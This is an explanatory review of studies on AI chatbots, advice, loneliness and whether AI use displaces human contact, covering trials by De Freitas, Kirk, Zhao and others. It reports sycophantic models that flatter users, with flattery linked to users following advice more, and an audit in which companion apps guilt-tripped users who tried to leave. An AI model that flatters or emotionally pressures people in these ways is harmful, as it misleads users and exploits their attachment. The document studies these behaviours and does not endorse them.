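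People also tend to choose sycophantic AI after trying the alternatives. In the fifth study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people briefly discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, labelled only as models A, B and C. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, against the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose another model to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

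Developers train models partly on users' ratings, which can unintentionally make the models more sycophantic. Developers also have a commercial reason to keep whatever brings users back, and a less flattering model can look like a worse product. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) reported two studies in which experts compared language models' advice with the most popular advice on Reddit. The experts ranked the models' advice higher overall, and GPT-4o beat the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy.

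People also prefer criticism to be tactful. Isley and colleagues asked participants to compare two replies that both blamed the person asking. Participants rated the more tactful version of a Reddit comment 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale, and thought the person would be more likely to listen to it. When a model had written the original reply, making it more tactful added only 0.13 points, probably because it was already fairly tactful. The participants were judging a stranger's quarrel, and they might have liked criticism of their own behaviour less, even if it was tactful.

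### Advice that doesn't flatter

Researchers know more about the harm sycophantic advice can do than about the good better advice can do. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the critical AI left people more willing to make amends than the sycophantic one did, but there was no group without AI to show whether the critical AI was better than none. *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) quotes a young man who asked a chatbot to assess an argument and accepted its judgement that he was "on the wrong side". One person's recollection can't show how often this happens or whether the chatbot was right. An AI that always pushes back would be a poor remedy because it may criticise people who did nothing wrong, as *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) points out.

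An adviser can accept Ruth's feelings without endorsing what she did. UCLA Anderson Review's *AI Chatbots That Lead With Empathy Can Help Manage Workplace Anger* describes a study by Hanqiu Li and Margaret Shih in which more than 1,200 people described something that had made them angry at work, and a chatbot then helped them calm down. Anger fell by 1.18 points on a seven-point scale when the chatbot first acknowledged their feelings, and by 0.92 when it didn't. It fell further, by 1.49 and 1.24 points respectively, when people wrongly believed that the chatbot was a human expert. The researchers didn't measure how people then treated their colleagues, and some of the anger would probably have faded without any conversation.

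The few attempts to improve how people handle an actual conflict are very small. *Conflict Solving Through Chatbot-Guided Reflection* describes a pilot in which 12 people used a chatbot to work through possible sources of a conflict. They improved mainly on one measure, clarifying perceptions.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *ASIDE*, tried to solve the problem of an AI hearing only one side of a conflict. One interviewee said her partner's AI had made their conflict worse after hearing only his account, and warned of "two AIs analyzing the conflict rather than two people understanding each other."

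Their system replays a couple's text-message argument as a scene with two cartoon figures. An AI guesses what each person was feeling at each point. Each partner separately corrects the guesses about their own feelings, then edits the guesses about their partner's. They then watch the scene together and see where one misread the other. If Ruth and Dana used it, Ruth might discover that a message she took as an attack was Dana's attempt to ask what she had done wrong.

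Zhang and colleagues cite 25 earlier experiments in which people understood someone better after asking for that person's view, but not after trying to imagine it. These results are a good reason to involve both people. Their own study was exploratory, with 10 couples and no comparison group. The couples said the scene helped them step back from their argument. But they had all agreed to revisit it together, and people in the middle of a bitter quarrel may refuse to do that.

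### Whether following the advice makes people better off

Most of these experiments measure only what people feel or intend. In a UK trial, Luettgau and colleagues asked 2,302 people what they had done since a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o two to three weeks earlier. The participants had discussed their health, career or relationships or, in the comparison group, their hobbies.

Of the people who discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the AI's advice. GPT-4o also gave the hobby group suggestions, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed them. People weren't much more cautious when their problem was more serious. Of those who described their problem as very severe, 62% reported following the advice. Overall sycophancy wasn't clearly linked to following advice, but in an exploratory analysis, people whose conversations contained more flattery followed it more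 often.

The advice didn't improve well-being more than talking about hobbies did. Immediately afterwards, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about it. By the follow-up the difference had disappeared, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out all but a very small benefit over the hobby chat. People who said they had followed the advice felt better than those who hadn't, but the same was true in the hobby group. In both groups, those who followed the advice may simply have been more ready to make changes in their lives.

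A chatbot built for one problem may help more. Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, randomly assigned 254 people who had been through a breakup to a survey alone or a survey followed by one session with a chatbot that helped them to see the breakup differently. The chatbot reduced their distress, and exploratory results suggest that a smaller advantage remained over the following month. But the comparison group had no conversation, so some of the benefit may have come from simply having one. In the UK trial, both groups had a friendly conversation, so that benefit would not appear as a difference between them.

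The UK trial also measured only the well-being of the person who received the advice. Many participants had talked about their partners, friends and relatives, but the researchers didn't ask those people whether they were better off.

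## Keeping a person company

People also talk to chatbots for company. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, a trial by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, began with a survey of 2,028 British adults. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 8% did so every week. Most of them used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT rather than apps designed for companionship.

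Experiments on whether such chatbots relieve loneliness seem to contradict each other. One team found that talking to an AI helped as much as talking to a person, and another found that it helped no more than writing one sentence in a journal. Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers compared the chatbot with, and some from how soon after the conversation they measured loneliness.

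### Compared with little or nothing

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports the most favourable results. In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes on one of five activities and answered three questions about loneliness immediately before and after. The chatbot used in the experiment ran on GPT-3.

| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before (out of 100) | Loneliness after |
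|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with an AI they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Loneliness fell by 6.8 points in the AI group and rose by 4.9 in the group that sat alone with their thoughts, a difference of 11.7 points. The researchers also concluded that the AI worked as well as a person and better than YouTube, but the groups are too small to establish either claim. From the published figures, the AI could have been anywhere from about 6 points better than the human partner to 7 points worse. Its advantage over YouTube was 3.7 points, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 8.

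A second experiment lasted a week. One group chatted for 15 minutes a day with a companion based on GPT-4 that remembered earlier conversations. People in the comparison group only rated their loneliness once a day, which took under 90 seconds. Loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points during each chat (*d* = 0.20), and people who had just chatted were about 5.5 points less lonely than the comparison group.

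This relief doesn't seem to have built up from day to day. Before their daily chats, the AI group averaged 36.6 across the week. The comparison group averaged 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth. The AI group therefore seems to have started each chat about as lonely as people who had no chatbot. The published version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), describes the benefit as "momentary". Loneliness declined over the week in both groups, perhaps because being asked every day how you feel is mildly comforting.

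Participants rated their loneliness before and after each chat, so they could easily guess the aim of these experiments. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people rated their loneliness only after the chat, and the chatbot still had an effect.

One study suggests a much longer benefit. According to PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, people who used Replika, a commercial companion chatbot, were less lonely one, three and five months later than a group that had access to counselling and attended events about mental health. The two groups started out about equally lonely. But people with access to counselling don't necessarily use it, so the comparison group may have had much less regular conversation than the Replika group.

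### Compared with word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They gave the comparison group a pastime because most people don't spend a free quarter of an hour doing nothing. Participants submitted time-stamped screenshots as proof, and both groups averaged 6.6 days a week.

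Among the 155 people who finished, the two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness or in "social health", which the researchers measured with 18 questions on topics such as belonging and satisfaction with friends. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.45 and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. A large benefit or harm is therefore unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a small one.

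After one and two weeks, the Replika group reported wanting company more, scoring about half a point higher on a five-point scale that asked whether people wanted or needed someone to talk to, support or company "right now". By the end of the third week, the difference was no longer significant. Replika may have made company more appealing or left people feeling that they lacked it, but the scale can't distinguish between these explanations.

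Averages could hide larger effects on some people. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike, for example by agreeing that it could feel love or was conscious of them, reported that it had affected their relationships more (a correlation of 0.52), mostly for the better. But participants who attributed minds to the word games also tended to report that the games had affected their relationships (0.33). Games like Wordle probably had little effect on anyone's relationships, so part of both correlations may come from people who give high ratings to everything. Seeing Replika as humanlike also had no significant link with social health, which people rated without reference to the chatbot.

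Guingrich and Graziano propose that people who want connection see a chatbot as more humanlike, and that the chatbot then affects their relationships more. Their data fit this account, but they didn't randomly assign how humanlike Replika seemed. Someone whose friendships improved that month for other reasons might have credited Replika and warmed to it.

### Compared with a fellow student

In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (2026), Li, Folk and colleagues at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some texted with Sam, a chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend. Others texted with a randomly chosen fellow first-year student or wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

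On the fifteenth day, only the students who had texted a person were less lonely than at the start. Those who had texted the chatbot Sam were about as lonely as those who had kept a journal. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that Sam did reduce negative mood compared with journaling. This fits the week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, in which people felt better straight after a chat but were no less lonely when they came back the next day.

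The two teams' results about human partners are also compatible, because the partners differed. In the 15-minute experiment, the human was an anonymous online worker whom the participant would never meet again. In Vancouver, the partner attended the same university. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the pairs had also met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting, and that a third of them exchanged contact details at the end. A single chat with a stranger may do no more than a chat with an AI, but two weeks of messages can turn a stranger into someone to spend time with.

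The researchers prefer another explanation. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it to feel that they matter. This is plausible, but the trial can't separate it from the prospect of a real friendship. Researchers could test this by pairing students with people at a distant university whom they had no chance of meeting. If giving support explains the result, those students should become less lonely too.

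With about 100 people in each group, the trial could also have missed an effect of Sam smaller than about *d* = 0.4. Most of the students weren't very lonely at the start, and they lived among thousands of potential friends. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher, thinks AI companions might do more for isolated people, such as some elderly adults. The researchers also found willing partners for these students, and isolated people can't count on someone doing that for them.

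### Compared with other chatbots

A chatbot's personality affects how much it reduces loneliness, at least in the short term. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 1,381 people chatted for 15 minutes with one of three chatbots, all based on GPT-4. A caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and a formal assistant by 2.1, while a chatbot that could help only with grammar, arithmetic and converting units didn't reduce it. People also felt more heard by the companion (71 out of 100) than by the assistant (25). But the researchers had told the assistant to avoid personal interaction, so it was probably colder than the assistants people normally use.

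Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, looked for differences over a longer period. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, in a 3×3 design. This means that they varied two features independently, with three versions of each, which gave nine groups:

| | Any topic | Impersonal topics | Personal topics |
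|---|---|---|---|
| **Text** | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
| **Neutral voice** | Group 4 | Group 5 | Group 6 |
| **Engaging voice** | Group 7 | Group 8 | Group 9 |

The design lets researchers compare, for example, everyone who typed with everyone who used the engaging voice, about 327 people in each group. Neither feature had a significant effect on the outcomes, which were loneliness, socialising with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. The March 2025 version of the paper reported some differences between conditions, which this result replaces. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether using it made people more or less lonely than they would otherwise have been.

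People who used ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. This is only a correlation, because people decided for themselves how long to talk.

Heavy chatbot use can be linked to loneliness even when the chatbot has no effect. Suppose 200 people take part in a study, and 50 of them go through a breakup in the second week. Those 50 talk to the chatbot for 20 minutes a day and finish with an average loneliness score of 60. The other 150 talk to it for five minutes a day and finish at 40. The heavy users end up 20 points lonelier, but the breakups caused both the loneliness and the extra use. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start wouldn't help, because the breakups came later.

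Heavy use may still cause harm. Surveys that follow people for a year, such as one described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, can't easily show whether it does, because they too only observe how much people choose to use chatbots. Zhao and colleagues instead took AI away from participants.

### Making one model more or less friendly

Kirk and colleagues used a more precise method to vary how much an AI tries to form a relationship with its user. A relationship-seeking model jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, tells the user about itself and shows interest in their life. If someone writes that they have had a terrible day, it might answer, "Oh no, I hate days like that! Tell me everything." A relationship-avoiding model might ask which aspect of the day requires assistance. (Both replies are invented.)

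The researchers controlled this behaviour with a steering vector. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every piece of the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer while the model is running:

new activations = old activations + λ × *v*

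Here *v* is the steering vector and λ is the dose. At λ = 0 the model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, behaves normally. A positive λ makes it more relationship-seeking, and a negative λ more relationship-avoiding.

To find *v*, the researchers generated about 16,000 training examples, each with a warm and a cold reply to the same message. The training procedure measures how far the vector favours the warm reply:

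gain = log(steered ÷ unsteered probability of the warm reply) − log(steered ÷ unsteered probability of the cold reply)

It then adjusts *v* to reduce the following loss:

loss = −log σ(0.1 × *d* × gain), where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*x*)

In this formula *d* is a sign, not an effect size. It is +1 when the procedure adds the vector and −1 when it subtracts it, and the choice is random. If adding the vector doubles the probability of the warm reply and halves that of the cold one, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626. When the procedure subtracts the vector, the loss falls if the cold reply becomes more likely, so the same vector works in both directions.

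Researchers steered the model instead of writing "be warm" or "be formal" in the system prompt because users can override such instructions. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, prompted models shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25.

Warmer settings of the vector also made the model more sycophantic. Its sycophancy score rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest, across a somewhat wider range of doses than the trial used. Some of the trial's effects may therefore come from flattery rather than friendliness.

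### A month with a friendlier AI

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five doses, from −1 to +1 in steps of 0.5. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or British politics. For a random half of participants, the model had access to earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% finished the study, and dropout was similar across conditions.

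The table compares people who had a relationship-seeking model (the two positive doses) with those who had a relationship-avoiding one (the two negative doses).

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 points |
| How helpful it was | No detectable difference (+0.2 points) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 points |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points |
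| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after a month | No detectable difference (0.00 SD) |
| Social health after a month | No detectable difference (+0.04 SD) |

Liking, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship were highest at a dose of about λ = 0.5 and lower at λ = 1, so more friendliness isn't always more appealing. People may find it off-putting when a machine claims to have too much of a human life. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 on the same behaviour. The median model from 2025 corresponded to a dose of about 0.28, so ordinary assistants were already fairly close to the most appealing setting.

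The appeal of the relationship-seeking models also faded. In the first session, people found them 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points, partly because people had come to find the relationship-avoiding models more engaging. A single-session experiment would have overestimated how much people enjoy a friendly AI in the long run.

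The null results for health are more informative than most because the estimates are precise. The interval for emotional health runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, and the one for social health from −0.02 to 0.10, so friendliness made very little difference to either. The social health result also bears on Guingrich and Graziano's idea that a chatbot affects people's relationships more when it seems humanlike. The relationship-seeking models seemed much more like friends and somewhat more conscious, but they didn't detectably change people's social health.

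The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (−0.06 standard deviations). The researchers also compared both groups with 1,506 people in a separate study who talked to the AI only once. After a month, people who had daily personal conversations were no worse off than those who had a single conversation, while people who had talked about politics were slightly better off. This evidence is weaker because the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people between the two studies. It suggests that discussing personal matters with this AI every day mostly failed to help people, rather than harming them.

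### Emotional dependence

Emotional dependence on a chatbot means relying on it for comfort so much that being without it is distressing. People can enjoy a chatbot and return to it often without being dependent on it, as they can with a word game like Wordle. Four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial, 62% of the word-game players who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept playing, but only 22% of the Replika group had kept chatting.

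Kirk and colleagues looked for people who wanted the AI more while liking it less, a pattern that also occurs in addiction. They measured wanting by how sad participants felt at the end of each week's conversations. By this definition, 23% of participants showed signs of dependence. The researchers estimate that one more person will show the pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The estimate was one more for every 11 people when they compared personal conversations with a relationship-seeking model to political conversations with a relationship-avoiding one.

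Those figures probably overstate the danger. Sadness increased mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the AI, so they may have been sadder because the loss was close rather than because they had become more attached. The pattern also includes people whose feelings barely changed, because it depends only on whether their ratings rose or fell. Fitting the pattern isn't a diagnosis, and the average participant's health didn't suffer.

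The researchers also let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI at the end of the study, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single conversation. But many people are polite to machines, and participants who used the coldest model said goodbye surprisingly often. Overall, participants weren't significantly more likely to say goodbye to relationship-seeking models than to relationship-avoiding ones.

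Participants in all these trials used the chatbot because researchers paid them to, usually for a few minutes a day. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot for three hours every night may respond differently. A trial of the general public will include few such people, so serious harm to them could be missed in its average results.

### What the experiments recorded about contact with people

| Study | Measure of contact with people | Period |
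|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | None, only loneliness | 15 minutes or a week |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Satisfaction with relationships, and whether the activity had helped or harmed them | 21 days, with a follow-up four weeks later |
| Li and colleagues | Whether pairs exchanged contact details | Two weeks |
| Fang and colleagues | Self-reported socialising | Four weeks |
| Kirk and colleagues | Six questions about friends and relatives | Before and after four weeks |

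Loneliness is a poor substitute for these measures because it depends on how much company people want as well as how much they have. If Ruth talks to Replika every evening and stops minding that Dana never calls, she will score as less lonely even though she sees Dana no more than before. She may even see Dana less, since loneliness is one reason people call each other.

The Lubben scale, the six questions Kirk and colleagues used, comes closer. It measures how many relatives and friends a person is in touch with at least once a month, could confide in and could call on for help. But the researchers combined the answers with those about loneliness into a single score for social health, which could make an effect on contact alone hard to see. The scale also counts people rather than the hours spent with them. If Ruth used to ring her sister every Sunday and now rings her once a month, her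 answer about how many relatives she is in touch with stays the same.

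## Finding out whether AI takes the place of other people

The displacement hypothesis is that AI use reduces contact with people. If Ruth spends her evenings with a companion chatbot, she has less time for friends. If she asks ChatGPT how to make her mother's soup instead of phoning her mother, she misses a conversation that might soon have turned to other things. Some chatbots also make users feel that they have to look after the chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) cites an audit of six major companion apps, five of which put emotional pressure on users who tried to leave, for example by accusing them of neglect. Someone who feels that a chatbot needs them may have less care left for people.

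The rival hypothesis is that AI helps people spend more time together. AI might finish Ruth's work by five and leave her evening free, or give her the confidence to ring Dana. De Freitas uses "secure base", a term from attachment theory, for a relationship that gives someone the confidence to go out and deal with the world.

Both hypotheses could be true of the same population. De Freitas cites a survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which a third had chosen an AI companion over a person for a serious conversation, and 18% used one to practise dealing with people.

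### The same worry about the internet

Researchers had a similar argument about the internet. In 1998 Robert Kraut and colleagues published a study of 169 people in Pittsburgh during their first year or two online. Those who used the internet more went on to talk less with their families and became lonelier. When the team later returned to the original participants, most of the harm had disappeared. In a new sample, internet use was mostly associated with more social contact, but introverts and people with little support did worse. In 2002 Nie and Hillygus found, using time diaries, that people who used the internet at home spent less time with friends and family, which was not true of use at work.

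These studies suggest that effects on new users may not last, and that the same technology can affect people differently depending on who they are and where they use it. Kraut also co-wrote two of the AI studies described below.

A general decline in conversation isn't evidence that AI is taking the place of other people, because the decline began before ChatGPT was released in 2022. The Association for Psychological Science reports an analysis of audio recordings from more than 2,000 people, which estimated that daily speech fell by 28% between 2005 and 2019.

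### Which came first?

A panel study surveys the same people more than once, to find out whether chatbot use comes before loneliness or after it. Suppose researchers ask people in January and July how lonely they are, from 0 to 100, and how many minutes a day they talk to a chatbot. They then compare people who started out alike in one respect:

| People compared | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy chatbot users | Loneliness 40 | Loneliness 46 |
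| Light users who were equally lonely in January | Loneliness 40 | Loneliness 42 |
| Lonely people | 10 minutes a day | 16 minutes a day |
| Less lonely people who used chatbots equally in January | 10 minutes a day | 12 minutes a day |

Here, chatbot use predicts a later rise in loneliness, and loneliness predicts a later rise in chatbot use. Researchers normally use everyone's data at once, with an equation such as

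July loneliness = *a* + *b* × January loneliness + *c* × January chatbot use

If *c* is above zero, people who used chatbots more in January ended up lonelier than their January loneliness would predict.

But chatbot use can come before loneliness without causing it. If Ruth talks to a chatbot in January about a friendship that is already failing, she may be lonely in July because the friendship has ended, not because of the chatbot.

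Measurement error can also produce a false effect. Suppose chatbots have no effect on loneliness, and heavy users are always 10 points lonelier than light users. If 30% of the variation in January answers within each group is measurement error, adjusting for those answers removes only about 7 of the 10 points, and the remaining 3 look like harm from the chatbot.

With three or more surveys, researchers can compare each person with their own usual level, which removes stable differences between people. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* used three surveys, but the software couldn't find a stable solution for a model that makes this comparison. In a simpler model, students who felt supported by AI were later less lonely, but they were also more anxious about social situations, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness.

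### Two studies that followed people for a year

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed 2,149 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia up to four times over 12 months. At each survey, between 26% and 30% reported that they had used chatbots socially, such as for company or advice about life decisions (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*).

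People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their social chatbot use tended to feel more isolated four months later. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and about the same size. He warned against calling them a "spiral", because other changes in people's lives might explain them. The surveys asked about some of these changes, such as breakups and moves, but couldn't cover them all.

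The result also depends on the measure. Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still turned to chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't predict a significant loss of connection. Dunn suggests that people's general sense of connection is more stable, so chatbots are less likely to change it. That is plausible, but an effect that appears on one question and not on a fuller scale deserves less confidence, and Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory. They suspect that easy conversations with AI replace better ones with people, but a feeling of isolation doesn't show how often someone saw their friends.

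*Living with AI Companions* measured contact with other people. The researchers surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the first survey tended to do so at the second (β = 0.43). At the second survey, more intensive users spent less time with people in person (β = −0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (β of about 0.14). Multiplying the last two coefficients gives an indirect link between chatbot use and well-being of about −0.02 standard deviations.

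Lower in-person contact explains only about a quarter of the link between intensive use and lower well-being, although the researchers conclude that it is the main explanation. After they accounted for contact, a link of −0.06 remained. It was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07), but that doesn't mean it is zero. Also, three of the six well-being questions were about loneliness, belonging or support from others, so people who saw others more were likely to score higher.

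A bigger problem is that the data can't show whether chatbot use or a lack of in-person contact came first. The researchers asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, at the same time as the chatbot use they compared it with. Chatbots may have replaced time with other people, but the data fit equally well with people turning to chatbots because they had few people to see.

The researchers acknowledge that two surveys can't show how use and well-being affect each other over time, that the data were self-reported, and that Character.AI may have changed during the study. They also lost 63% of the original sample, largely because people had left the website used to recruit them. Those who returned had started with lower well-being and less intensive chatbot use. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but they couldn't adjust for reasons for dropping out that they hadn't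 measured.

### Adding a daily conversation with an AI

An experiment avoids the question of which came first, because the researchers decide who uses AI. Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked half of 12,365 French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI of their choice for 28 days. The others carried on as usual.

Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the people who talked to AI became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, had more depressive feelings and ate dinner alone more often. They also spent less time with friends and family in person, even though they found the conversations pleasant. The study's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, lists solitary meals and meetings with friends or relatives among its outcomes, so the researchers didn't choose these measures after seeing the data.

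This is stronger evidence of displacement than the panel studies provide, and most trials that gave people a companion chatbot didn't measure contact with other people so directly. But a sample this large can detect effects of about *d* = 0.05, so a statistically significant effect may still be very small.

The harm may also have come from what people talked about. Fréget told Osmonbekov that talking to an AI might reinforce grievances or prolong brooding, which could leave people less inclined to go out. Keeping a daily diary about personal problems might do the same. Testing this would require a group that wrote about personal matters every day without AI.

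### Taking AI away for two weeks

Most people don't use AI mainly for personal conversations. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages were about relationships or personal reflection. If AI displaces people only when it acts as a companion, it should have little effect on most users' social lives. But it may also replace everyday exchanges, such as asking someone for a recipe or an idea for work.

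To test whether AI takes the place of other people, Zhao and colleagues blocked 625 American ChatGPT users from AI assistants between May and July 2026, 306 of them for 14 days and 319 for one day. Zhao told Dolan (2026, *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*) that many earlier experiments had introduced AI to new users, whereas this team wanted to study the effects of sustained use. Participants already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them, and about a fifth said they had never used AI socially.

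A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked each participant's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. The one-day group also had to give up AI, to make the study's aim harder to guess. The table shows how the two-week group changed compared with the one-day group.

| Outcome | Difference (SD) | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
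| In-person interactions | +0.18 | Yes |
| People they interacted with each day | +0.15 | Yes |
| Time spent socialising each day | +0.13 | No, but the difference grew significantly over the two weeks |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No |
| Time spent working each day | −0.05 | No |
| Loneliness two weeks after the ban | −0.16 | Yes |

Mood and general well-being didn't change significantly during the ban or by the follow-up.

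Some participants described exchanges that AI might displace, such as asking a relative for a recipe or thinking up ideas with colleagues. But people explicitly mentioned asking others for help or company instead of AI in only 7.7% of the two-week group's written answers. They said more generally that they had sought more interaction in 18.8% of answers, and reported little or no change in their social lives in 42.3%.

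Without AI, people's contact with others increased and their working time didn't rise. If AI had been freeing time for friends, work should have taken longer without it and left less time for seeing people. The result is evidence against that idea, but it isn't conclusive, because an office worker with fixed hours may go home at five with or without ChatGPT's help, and get less done without it.

Giving up AI had no larger effect on loneliness among people who used it for longer each day, but it did have a larger effect among those who had had a ChatGPT account for longer. This is evidence against the idea that AI displaces people by using up hours, because the heaviest users would then have gained the most. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines. Someone who has used ChatGPT for three years may no longer think of asking their brother about the car. But the researchers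 didn't randomly assign how long people had had an account, and early adopters may differ in other ways.

### How far to trust the two-week result

The effects are small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the person from the two-week group would be less lonely about 53% of the time. The uncertainty is also large. The 95% interval for the effect on loneliness, which we calculated from the reported *p*-value, runs from about −0.19 to −0.01.

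The social results all come from self-reports, and participants knew whether they had given up AI for a day or two weeks. Many people think that less screen time is good for their social lives, and some may have answered accordingly. Research on demand characteristics suggests that this could produce effects of 0.1 or 0.2 on a rating scale. A general tendency to give cheerful answers is less likely, because people in the two-week group didn't report better moods, even though they stood to earn an $80 bonus. But they may have expected giving up AI to improve their social lives in particular.

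Among participants who finished, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group gave up AI as instructed. The researchers also couldn't detect use of Google's Gemini on a phone unless the participant admitted it. Both noncompliance and undetected use would make the measured effect smaller than the effect of giving up AI completely.

The result two weeks after the ban is harder to interpret. In the follow-up, 76% of the people originally assigned to the two-week group responded, compared with 66% of those assigned to the one-day group. The larger estimate (−0.16 instead of −0.10) doesn't show that the effect grew, because the two intervals overlap heavily and the analyses and participants differed.

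It is also strange that people stayed less lonely when the logs showed no clear reduction in their ChatGPT use. If AI had been taking the place of their friends, it should have done so again when they went back to using it. Perhaps two weeks was long enough to revive some friendships, but this is a guess, because the follow-up didn't include questions about contact with people.

Zhao and colleagues are more cautious than their title, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They write that AI "may" displace contact with other people, and that they found no effect on general well-being "at least" over two weeks. They disclose that they changed their planned main analysis, although the planned method gave similar estimates. They found that people who socialised more after one week, or enjoyed it more, were later less lonely, but they call this finding exploratory.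 They don't recommend giving up AI, because people would lose its benefits.

Giving up almost any absorbing use of a screen might have had an effect similar to that of the AI ban, and testing this would take a separate experiment. Earlier studies found that people also spent more time with others offline after giving up social media. In 9.2% of the written answers about the AI ban, people mentioned more free time or fewer distractions because they were on their devices less.

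### When AI brings people together

*Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Difficult Conversations* (Maheshka, Folk and Dunn, 2026) reports the trial that gives the best evidence that AI can lead to human contact. Participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the other half talked to an AI about an unrelated topic. Those who prepared were more likely to have the real conversation, according to the Association for Psychological Science. The AI's friendliness during the rehearsal didn't seem to make the real conversation disappointing.

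Dunn thinks the AI mainly helps people work out how to begin. Ruth might know she should ring Dana but not what to say after "hello". Still, the comparison group didn't prepare at all, so twenty minutes with a notebook might have helped as much. And having one more difficult conversation doesn't mean someone sees more of their friends overall.

People often cite *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, a six-week trial of a well-being app, as evidence that AI can strengthen people's ties to a community. The app, Flourish, has a chatbot that suggests activities such as complimenting someone or having a meaningful conversation. Among 486 students from three American colleges, those with the app reported more belonging and a faster fall in loneliness than those on a waiting list. The paper's summary also lists feeling closer to their college as a significant gain, but that difference was not significant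 (*p* = 0.07). The standardised coefficients for all three outcomes were tiny, at 0.03 or 0.04.

The trial didn't record how much time students spent with people. Two of its authors work for the company that makes Flourish, and De Freitas, who is also an author, holds shares in the company. De Freitas cites the trial as early evidence that AI can serve as a secure base, but acknowledges that this claim has the weakest support of those in the review.

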